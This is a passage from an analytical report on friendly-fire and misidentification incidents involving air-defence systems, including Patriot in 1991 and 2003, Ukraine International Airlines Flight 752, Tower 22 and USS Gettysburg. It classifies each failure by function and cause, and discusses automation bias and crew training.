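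Evidence from Israel also suggests a low interception rate. Israeli teams searched the ground promptly after each attack, and in 1993 both the former defence minister Moshe Arens and the wartime chief of staff Dan Shomron said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The Army's figure of 40 percent would mean six. The Army's 59 percent is therefore hard to believe, but there is no reliable figure to replace it, because the Israeli studies remain unpublished and Saudi Arabia had no comparable searches.

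Kill assessment was more convincing in the 2003 Iraq war because it no longer depended only on the battery that fired. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board called eight of them successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and it judged the ninth a probable success. Intercepts were also easier to assess because the Iraqi missiles did not break up in flight.

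Inflated claims about Patriot's success in 1991 may have contributed to its shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, writes that the Army left the Gulf War "very full of itself" and came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode without good reason. He declines to judge how many Scuds Patriot hit. But if the Army trusted Patriot because of its reported success rate, errors in kill assessment helped create that trust.

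### A Tornado that matched the rule for a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radar transmissions, heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

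According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot crew followed the rules of engagement. The computer misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria for such missiles were very broad, covering those from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

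This resembles unrepresentative training data in a learned model, because criteria based on one population of missiles were applied to a different one. According to Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons whom *Machine Failing* quotes, operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in the crews' training.

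A working IFF transponder would have prevented the shot. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the crew might get no cockpit warning of such a failure. Ground staff had found its encrypted mode, Mode 4, working before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any interrogation during the mission. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

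The battery's Mode 4 IFF equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry found that this made the accident more likely. With the codes loaded, the battery could have identified the Tornado if the aircraft's fault was limited to Mode 4, but not if its whole transponder had lost power.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might explain the missing codes. It also judged that a fuller picture of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

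Training made the crew less likely to question the label. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises concentrated on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile aimed at their radar, so tighter criteria would have been better protection than asking the crew to hesitate.

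The inquiry listed other contributing factors, including a return route planned without regard to where the Patriots were. Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister who presented its findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

### An F-16 and an F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. The Defense Science Board reports that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy system. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* states that the missile destroyed the battery, while Fox News mentions only an attack on a radar. Pilots were already afraid to fly near Patriots because the radars often locked on to friendly aircraft.

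About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Commanders had tried to prevent a repeat of the Tornado shooting by keeping launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to check before it fired.

Hawley reconstructs what followed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, wanted to prepare for a shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a newer type that has its own radar seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. Because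 the track was false, there was no missile for the seeker to find, and it found the F/A-18 instead.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding adds that such "ghost tracks" could arise when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board, however, writes that the system classified one of the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. Better identification might help if the software misclassified a real aircraft. But if it created a track where nothing was flying, as Hawley believes, no identification rule could classify it correctly, and engineers would have to find and remove the interference. Much of the evidence is secret, and even the board often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

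An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight. The director had used a safeguard that commanders had improvised in the previous ten days or so, and the safeguard turned a routine order to prepare into an order to fire.

The Air Force responded by barring the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission, which often takes longer to obtain than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. Patriot did not fire again in the campaign. The restriction reduced the risk of another wrongful engagement but increased the risk of a missed threat. It caused no harm because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

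### Thousands of friends for every enemy

Patriot fired in 11 engagements in 2003, and two of them (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent (three out of 12) because Ding includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire. The failure rate per sortie was very low. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties.

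The Defense Science Board used the same comparison to explain the accidents. There were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. The roughly 60 Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two million observations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful engagement, would result in two wrongful engagements on average.

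The board criticised three things in particular. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not let them combine their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced many friendly aircraft.

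The proposed remedy was more operator control. Hawley supports closer oversight but doubts that people can provide it reliably. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to hit and commanders would accept great risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. Its automatic mode gave crews few opportunities to influence a decision, and early guidance was not to use it.

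The work also makes it hard for people to stay attentive. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 1991 the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews, although Hawley's 1992 paper warned about relying on the automatic mode. Hawley had an interest in seeing his own prediction confirmed, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also describe crews being trained to trust the system.

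The Army later added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's labels. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, that operators still changed jobs before becoming expert, and that similar errors occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

The US Navy's Aegis is a useful comparison because it has much the same automatic functions as Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the Army biased its Patriot crews towards the machine, while the Navy biased its Aegis crews towards human judgement.

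| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| System picks out threats, crew decides whether to fire | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" setting |
| System fires unless the crew stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" setting |
| Official guidance | A 2002 manual makes automatic engagement the default | Several sailors help to identify a track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
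| Training | Rote drills and trust in the software | A 1991 manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty |

Crews could over-trust Patriot even when it was not in automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong label. The British account of the Tornado fits this description, since the crew launched the interceptor. They had a minute to check the label, but their training gave them little reason to do so. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

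The evidence for the Navy's side is thinner. The 1991 manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is not evidence of how that crew was trained. The passage that warns of faulty IFF also includes the instruction that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that distrusts its equipment can still shoot down an airliner by following that instruction. Kahn and colleagues also repeat the claim that Aegis had identified Flight 655 as civilian, which the official investigation does not support.

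The comparison also does not establish which approach is safer. It covers a handful of Patriot accidents and one Aegis accident, and does not count the friendly aircraft that Aegis crews met and left alone. The two services faced different traffic and threats. Having several people check a track helps only if they check it separately, and on the Vincennes, colleagues repeated one man's mistake. The study does show that two organisations can set up similar automation in very different ways, so testing the software alone would not predict how a crew will use it.

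### Where two categories fit

The table classifies the main failures by function and cause. Patriot had no AI component, so errors in its hand-written software count as operational under the definitions used so far.

| Failure | Function | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Range gate in the wrong place at Dhahran | Sense | Operational |
| Warning that gave no time limit | Communicate | Operational |
| Misses recorded as kills in 1991 | Kill assessment | Operational or human-interface |
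| Missile criteria broad enough to include a Tornado | Sense | Operational |
| No IFF reply, and Mode 1 codes not loaded | Sense | Operational |
| Weak link to battalion headquarters | Communicate | Operational |
| Crew's trust in the "missile" label | Engage | Human-interface or operational |
| False missile track before the F/A-18 shooting | Sense | Operational |
| Order to make launchers ready | Engage | Human-interface or operational |

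The row for 1991 combines an operational limit with a human-interface failure. The equipment could not measure whether the pellets had reached the Scud, and the screen then showed a symbol that looked like confirmation. Either a better sensor or a less misleading symbol would have helped, but the surviving evidence does not show which problem mattered more.

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado trusted the system in a way that fits the definition of automation bias, which belongs in the human-interface category. But the crew did what their instructors had taught them, and a different crew with the same training would probably have fired too. The failure therefore fits the operational category equally well, with doctrine as the cause. An investigator who chose only the human-interface category might retrain one crew and leave the doctrine unchanged.

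The order to the launchers also involved both a human error and a flaw in procedure. The director misunderstood what mode the batteries were in, and the standby procedure gave one command two possible meanings. A warning on the display that "ready" would release a shot might have prevented the accident, and so might a rule that crews leave automatic mode before making a launcher ready.

If the same criteria or track software had come from machine learning, several "operational" entries would move to the machine-learning column, though what happened to the aircraft would be the same. These entries would also move if hand-written rules counted as AI, as in Johnson's usage. The table therefore has many operational causes partly because the technology is old and partly because of the definition chosen.

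The F-16's attack on the Patriot has no row because the four functions describe a defender's engagement, and in this case the defender was the target. The Patriot's lock on a friendly jet can be classified under the sense function, but the F-16 pilot made the decision to fire.

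## Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles and has a range of about 12 kilometres. The design dates from 1986, and no machine learning is known to have been involved.

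Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then admitted it and blamed human error. Most of what is known about the launch comes from Iran's investigators, because outsiders have not had access to the launcher's recordings or its crew. The investigators published their main findings in *PS752 Accident Investigation* (Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, 2020). The country's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (AAIB) published the final report under the same title in 2021. Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, had a team of civil servants check Iran's account against classified intelligence and missile experts' opinions. It published the results in *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021).

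### Forty-three seconds

Five days before the accident, a US drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. At about 02:00 on 8 January, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that US forces used, and its air defences prepared for a counterattack. The Tor-M1 had reached its position west of Tehran around midnight. Iran's investigators say the crew moved it 100 metres at 04:54 and then failed to realign it with north. The AAIB put the alignment error at 105 degrees, while the earlier report gave 107.

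A launcher needs to know where north is to turn a radar echo into a compass direction. With the 107-degree error, everything on the screen appeared 107 degrees clockwise of its true bearing. Flight 752 was to the southeast, at 143 degrees, so the operator saw it at

$143 + 107 = 250 \text{ degrees}$

which is west-southwest, the side facing Iraq. Its course rotated too. The airliner was flying northwest, roughly towards the launcher, and the screen showed an object flying northeast towards Tehran.

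The table uses the times from the final report. The 2020 report gives the same times for the detection and the crash. Its times for the other four events are two or three seconds later, which is within its stated margin of error.

| Tehran time | Event | Seconds after detection |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the airliner | 0 |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report it to the coordination centre | 23 |
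| 06:14:39 | The operator fires a missile | 43 |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the airliner | 60 |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires again | 73 |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground | 267 |

Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, told reporters that the operator had 10 seconds to decide. He may have meant only the last part of the decision, since the operator took 43 seconds from detection to launch, 20 of them after the attempt to report.

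The operator apparently mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. The alignment error made this more likely but not inevitable, because it changed only the aircraft's apparent direction. The Government of Canada's experts pointed out that the error should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or climb, though they did not know how precisely this launcher displayed altitude.

IFF might have identified the airliner, whose transponder was working and whose signals civilian radars received normally. But the Canadian team could not establish whether the launcher had IFF equipment or whether anyone had switched it on. Russian military IFF equipment may also transmit in a radio band that civilian transponders do not answer, in which case it would get no reply from any airliner. The Tor-M1 can carry a television camera that might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark,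 but Iran has not disclosed whether the operator used one.

The operator probably relied on expectation where information was missing, as the crew of the Vincennes may have. Hajizadeh said that the air defence network had warned units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night. Iran had also been clearing civilian traffic from four routes near the Iraqi border. If the operator knew this, he would have had few innocent explanations for an object that seemed to come from there, so a precaution meant to protect airliners may have made Flight 752 look more dangerous.

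The attempt to report the target failed. The AAIB found no trace of the message in the coordination centre's recordings, and the Canadian team could not confirm that the operator sent it. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was overloaded or that someone had jammed it. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming or a cyberattack and thought an overload was more likely. But an overload should have affected other launchers, and Iran has not reported that it did.

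Under the procedures that the Civil Aviation Organization describes, the operator had no authority to fire after losing contact with the centre. These procedures put the centre "in the loop", but the launcher could evidently fire without its approval. The safeguard therefore depended on one person obeying a rule while expecting an attack.

### The second missile

The missile that exploded at 06:14:56 damaged the airliner but did not bring it down at once. The pilots tried to control it, and it turned right, apparently to return to the airport. The launcher's radar was still tracking the airliner, so the operator fired again 13 seconds after the explosion.

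This was correct as a kill assessment, because the target was still flying, but as on the Vincennes, it did not indicate that the target was an airliner. The explosion had also cut off the transponder signal, the best evidence that the aircraft was civilian, before the operator fired again. The Canadian team's experts thought the operator could probably have stopped either missile in flight by ending its radar guidance.

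It is unclear whether the second missile did damage. The launcher recorded a failure, but a video appears to show an explosion near the aircraft. AAIB tried to work out how far the second missile was from the aircraft using both missiles' last recorded positions. The first was 400 metres south of the airliner's track and the second was 500 metres north of it. Since the first missile had certainly damaged the aircraft, investigators moved both positions 400 metres north, which put the first on the track and the second 900 metres from it.

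This correction is rough because an error in heading displaces distant points more than near ones, so the same shift may not suit both missiles. At a range of 10 kilometres, the 2-degree difference between Iran's two figures for the misalignment would move a point by about 350 metres. AAIB was right not to rely on the result, and it drew no conclusion about the second missile.

### Why the airport was open

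Iran's military had assessed the danger to airliners before the attack on the bases in Iraq. AAIB summarises its ratings for the risk that Iranian air defences would misidentify a civilian aircraft while on watch:

| Flights | Risk of misidentification | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing between Iran and Iraq | Very high | Stop them |
| Passing over western Iran | High | Clear the routes gradually |
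| Leaving civilian airports | Low | Military clearance before engine start |

Only the last precaution applied to Flight 752. The pilots asked to start their engines at 05:51 and received permission four minutes later, so the military's coordination staff knew about the flight well before it took off at 06:12. The Canadian team found nothing in Iran's account showing whether anyone passed this information to the launcher.

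A list of departures might not have been enough to protect Flight 752, because an operator using it would have looked for the airliner to the southeast, while the screen showed it to the west-southwest. The list could have protected the airliner only if the launcher's heading had been right or if someone at a higher level had compared the two radar pictures.

Iran did not warn airlines about the danger around Tehran. At 03:40 the US aviation regulator banned American carriers from Iranian airspace because of possible "miscalculation or misidentification", but Ukraine was not on the notice's distribution list. British Airways learned of the missile attack at 03:25 and began keeping its aircraft out of the area before it received any official notice. No airline flying from the airport that morning restricted its flights because of the risk.

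The Government of Canada's team considered several theories about why Iran kept the airport open. One was that closing it would have alerted the United States to the coming attack, but that can't explain why it stayed open for hours after the attack. Another was that Iran wanted airliners in the sky to deter retaliation, but the team found no information to confirm this. Hajizadeh claimed that his forces had asked for all flights to stop, but the team found no support for that either.

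The AAIB acknowledged that the actual risk had been higher than predicted, and attributed this to an "unforeseen chain of events". It also noted that other flights had left safely. Iran says the launcher was on standby until 06:07, and the last departure before Flight 752 was at 05:39. If so, Flight 752 was the only airliner to take off while the misaligned launcher was active, and the earlier safe departures are weak evidence about the risk to Flight 752.

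The word "unforeseen" is also too generous. The Civil Aviation Organization identified four failures that led to the launch: the wrong heading, the lost message, the misidentification and the unauthorised shot. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each failure happened independently once in 100 engagements, all four would coincide once in 100 million, and a planner might reasonably ignore the possibility. But a high alert can cause a hurried set-up, a crowded network, an operator who expects missiles and a readiness to shoot, all on the same night. If it raised the chance of each failure to one in five, all four would coincide once in 625 engagements. The planners knew the alert was coming because their own side was about to cause it.

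### Operator error or failure by the authorities

Iran and Canada agree that the airliner was flying normally, that the operator probably mistook it for a threat, and that a misalignment of about 105 degrees is consistent with the evidence. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission, and no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down an airliner.

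AAIB and the Government of Canada disagree about what else belongs in the explanation. AAIB treated the military's conduct as outside its scope, apart from a narrow account of what the launcher's operator did. Canada objected that this left out the operator's training, the supervision of the launcher and the role of the rest of its crew, which normally numbers three or four. Canada also had information it could not confirm that the operator may have been an instructor on the system, which would make more training an unconvincing remedy.

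Both sides had reasons to assign responsibility as they did. The AAIB belongs to the same ministry as Iran's civil aviation authority and was investigating the Revolutionary Guards, a much more powerful institution. International rules also direct such investigations towards safety rather than blame. Canada was preparing to seek reparations from Iran, so it had an interest in finding fault with the state. According to AFP's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet absolves armed forces* (2021), Ukraine called the final report "a cynical attempt to hide" the true causes.

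Iran's earlier report contains one of the best arguments against ending an investigation at the operator's mistakes. In it, the Civil Aviation Organization warned that removing the people at fault does not prevent another accident if the conditions that led to their mistakes remain. The Canadian team mainly criticises Iran for not applying this reasoning to people higher in the chain of command.

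The most important factual dispute is whether the launcher was on standby between 04:54 and 06:07. The Canadian team thought this implausible for a unit on high alert. It also doubted that a 100-metre move would upset the alignment, since such vehicles do not normally need realigning after so short a drive. Another possibility is that the crew made a mistake when they first set up the launcher at midnight, though the team could not confirm this.

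Eight airliners took off after the attack on Iraq. If the launcher was active all night, they could have appeared on its screen in the wrong place, giving the operator's commanders several chances to notice the error. The Canadian team concluded that the commanders "very likely" missed these chances. If the radar was off until 06:07, they would not have had most of them. The criticism of the commanders, unlike the criticism of keeping the airport open, therefore depends heavily on rejecting Iran's timeline, and some of the intelligence used to reject it is secret.

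One test in Iran supports part of its account. During the judicial proceedings, investigators put two launchers at the original site, one with the alignment error and one without, and flew a Boeing 737 past them twice. Each time, the crew of the correctly aligned launcher saw the plane coming from the airport, while the other crew saw it coming from the west. AAIB observed only the civilian side of the test and the coordination with the military. The test confirms how the error affects the display, but not when the error arose or why the operator fired.

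### Which failure was the cause?

The table classifies each link separately.

| Link | Function | Cause | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher's heading set wrongly | Sense | Human-interface or operational | Its crew, or commanders who checked it |
| Airliner shown in the direction of Iraq | Sense | Operational | Anyone comparing the launcher's picture with another radar |
| Airliner taken for a cruise missile | Sense | Human-interface, or operational if the launcher had no usable IFF | The operator, or whoever equipped the launcher |
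| Message not received | Communicate | Operational | Planners of the network |
| Missile fired without approval | Engage | Operational, as a breach of procedure | The operator |
| Second missile fired | Kill assessment, then engage | Human-interface, through the same misidentification | The operator |
| Airport open and airlines not warned | None of the four | Operational | Military and civilian authorities |

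An investigator who treats the misidentification as the cause will classify the accident as a human-interface failure, while one who blames the lost message or the open airport will classify it as operational. Asking which failure was necessary for the accident doesn't settle the choice, because nearly every failure in the table was.

The airliner left 57 minutes late for a blameless reason: ground staff had to unload baggage to bring it under its weight limit. According to Iran's timeline, if it had left on time, it would have passed while the launcher was on standby. FlightGlobal observed that investigators did not appear to have explored the effect of the delay in their final analysis.

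For prevention, it is more useful to ask which change would have protected against the most errors. Closing the airport would have protected every departing airliner from any error at the launcher, while correcting the heading would have removed only one source of misidentification. By that standard, the decision to keep flying is the strongest candidate for correction, though this does not establish who deserves punishment.

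The four cause types cannot capture the main disagreement between the two governments, because an operator who breaks a firing rule and a state that leaves its airspace open both count as "operational". The last column separates these two cases better than the cause type does.

### Trials and claims

The courts have also focused on different parts of the chain of events. Iran's military prosecutor indicted ten people without naming them. In April 2023 a military court sentenced the launcher's commander to 13 years in prison and nine others to between one and three years. That outcome largely follows Iran's explanation that the people closest to the launch were at fault.

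The Ontario Superior Court ruled in May 2021 that the missile launches were intentional and an act of terrorism. The terrorism finding mattered because Canadian law generally bars lawsuits against foreign states but makes an exception for terrorism. Iran did not defend the case, and the court later awarded C$107 million plus interest to relatives of six victims. But in June 2021, the Canadian government's team concluded that although the operator meant to fire, it was unlikely that the operator knew the target was an airliner.

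A separate Ontario case concerned the airline's decision to fly. In June 2024 the Superior Court held that Ukraine International Airlines had failed to prove it was not negligent in assessing the risk, which removed the treaty limit on the compensation it might owe. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2025.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain brought a case against Iran at the International Court of Justice in July 2023. They argue that Iran breached a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aviation by failing to take all practicable measures to prevent the shootdown and failing to properly prosecute those responsible. In January 2024 the same four countries began proceedings at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, over the rule against using weapons on civilian aircraft in flight. The agency's council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction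 in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the next month. At that point, neither body had decided whether Iran was legally responsible for the deaths.

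## Tower 22, USS Gettysburg and Kuwait, 2024 to 2026

The operator who shot down Flight 752 had no contact with his coordination centre. In three more recent cases, American and allied forces had other radars, aircraft or intelligence to draw on and still misjudged what was in the air. A hostile drone hit a US base in Jordan in January 2024, a US cruiser shot down a US Navy jet that December, and Kuwaiti forces shot down three US jets in March 2026. No known public account reports AI or machine learning in any of these cases.

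### The drone at Tower 22

Tower 22 is a small base in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq, where about 350 US troops were stationed. Early on 28 January 2024 an attack drone struck its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 other people.

The next day, two anonymous US officials said preliminary accounts suggested that the attacking drone had been mistaken for a US drone returning to the base at the same time, so nobody tried to shoot it down (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

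Army investigators later reached a different conclusion in a report of more than 4,500 pages. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, although the Army withheld over half. At 05:30 the watch team was following a US drone as it finished a flight. A minute later their screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team and a powerful surveillance camera kept tracking the US drone, and about four minutes later the unknown object exploded on the base.

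The investigators blamed the crew's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The early explanation was right that a returning US drone played a part, but the released findings do not support the claim that someone mistook the attacker for that drone. A better way of identifying friendly drones would prevent such a mix-up, but the failure the investigators described calls for someone to keep watching the rest of the sky during a landing.

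The crew told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens, but also described two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. If one of those was the drone, the crew did assess it, but wrongly. Their radars did not determine whether an object was a drone, so the crew had to.

The troops at Tower 22 could not have shot the drone down even if they had identified it correctly, because they had only electronic equipment for disabling drones or pushing them off course. Four months earlier, Army Central, the headquarters for the region, had refused a request for a system that could shoot drones down. Army Central had only one available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployments. It also refused a request for a better radar.

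The crew could still have ordered everyone to take cover. A crew should sound an alarm on much weaker evidence than it needs to fire, because a false alarm disturbs the sleep of 350 people, while a mistaken shot can destroy a friendly aircraft. But a radar that can't tell drones from birds would set off many false alarms, and people would soon ignore them.

Several things discouraged the crew from giving the order. An enlisted leader rather than an officer ran the night shift, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". They were tired from 12-hour shifts, which the Army later cut to eight hours. About 90 minutes before the strike, an intelligence report warned them that militias were discussing an attack, but the second-in-command only told them to "stay vigilant". Neither this advice nor the Patriot office's 1991 warning about "very long run times" specified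 what crews should do differently.

The Washington Post also reports that the militants may have timed the attack for the landing, when the base had a limited view of incoming threats. If so, the failure also had an adversarial cause, although the attackers exploited the crew's attention and did not tamper with equipment.

### The jets that Gettysburg took for missiles

At 23:25 GMT on 21 December 2024 (22 December in the Red Sea), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members ejected before the missile destroyed the jet. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. According to Seck, the cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

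The crew thought they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area. The strike group had bombed Houthi targets hours earlier, and the Houthis had retaliated sooner than the crew expected.

The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the equipment faults in detail. The cruiser carried a later version of the Aegis combat system used on the Vincennes. Four sources of information about nearby aircraft were unreliable or limited.

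| Source | What it should provide | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | Old replies stayed on the display, replies in the encrypted Mode 5 were missing, and some replies did not match up with shared tracks |
| Link 16, a military data network | Tracks from other units, and reports from friendly aircraft of their own position and identity | The ship lost the link repeatedly in the days and hours before the shooting |
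| The ship's main radar | The ship's own tracks | The crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| An E-2D radar aircraft overhead | A view from another position | Its radar had problems |

Seck reports that Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening but came back roughly two hours before the shots. The outage therefore can't explain the shooting by itself, although the investigators still listed a fault in the aircraft's position and identity reports among the ship's deficiencies.

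The mismatch between IFF and the shared tracks is the most instructive fault. The ship used Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. A jet's transponder can reply correctly and the ship can receive the reply, but if the software does not attach it to the right track, the jet appears not to have replied. This differs from the Vincennes error, in which the crew attached another aircraft's reply to an airliner. TWZ does not establish which of the faults affected the two jets when the ship fired.

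The Navy knew the ship had problems. Ubirata Online, a Brazilian news site, quotes the investigation as saying that the system that lets the ship work with other units suffered "significant degradation" early in the deployment. According to one account cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), the ship's identification systems failed 11 times a day on average.

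But the people on watch did not know that IFF was failing, and this changed what a missing reply meant to them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that working equipment shows no reply from 2 percent of friendly aircraft, and that a cruise missile never replies. Let *f* be the share of the time that the ship's equipment fails to show any replies. Silence is then more likely from a missile than from a friendly aircraft by a factor of

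$\dfrac{1}{f + (1-f) \times 0.02}$

The factor is 50 if the equipment always works, but about 2 if it fails half the time. In the second case, a crew that wrongly believed its equipment always worked would treat silence as about 25 times stronger evidence than it was. The investigators blamed this kind of mistake, an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A second faulty source adds to the error, because a jet missing from both looks even more suspicious.

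### How the crew lost track of its own side

The Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. It returned on 18 December and took no part in planning the strikes on the Houthis. The air defence briefing for the night of the strikes went out without full approval and did not reach every unit. When the Houthis retaliated early, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Seck writes that this surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

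As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged. People on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, so two more aircraft approaching the carrier seemed to be part of an attack. The crew first marked both jets "unknown", then treated them as missiles.

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a naval blog post, reports that one of the cruiser's operators apparently recognised a jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer system. If true, this is important, and the post argues that speaking up might have prevented the shooting. Its account needs some caution because it also states that CEC was down that night, which is a different fault from the failure to match IFF replies with CEC tracks.

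The first sign of a mistake came when a military lawyer with the strike group noticed friendly markings on what the ship had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order the ship to cease fire for almost five minutes. A faster order would not have saved the jet that went down, but it might have prevented the second launch.

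Investigators held Hodges responsible. They found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, but also that his team could not help him regain an accurate picture of the situation. Task & Purpose quotes their view that the engagement "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". Hodges left command of the ship the following month, and the Navy has not published what discipline anyone received.

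The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives a much narrower explanation. It attributes the shooting to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", where colleagues firmly challenge a bad decision. It mentions no equipment fault. Yet Navy officials told reporters that the problem of making IFF work with other systems existed across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shooting on correcting Aegis deficiencies. That spending is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on people. Classifying the accident from the summary alone would therefore omit the software problems.

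### Which weapon fired over Kuwait

At about 07:00 local time on 2 March 2026, on the third day of the US war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had "mistakenly" shot them down. The statement did not name the weapon.

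The best available evidence suggests that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot down the three US F-15Es. Early rumours pointed to a Patriot, and the term "air defences" also suggests a missile battery on the ground. But people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory by 3 March (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report, based on three sources, that one fighter launched three missiles and hit all three jets.

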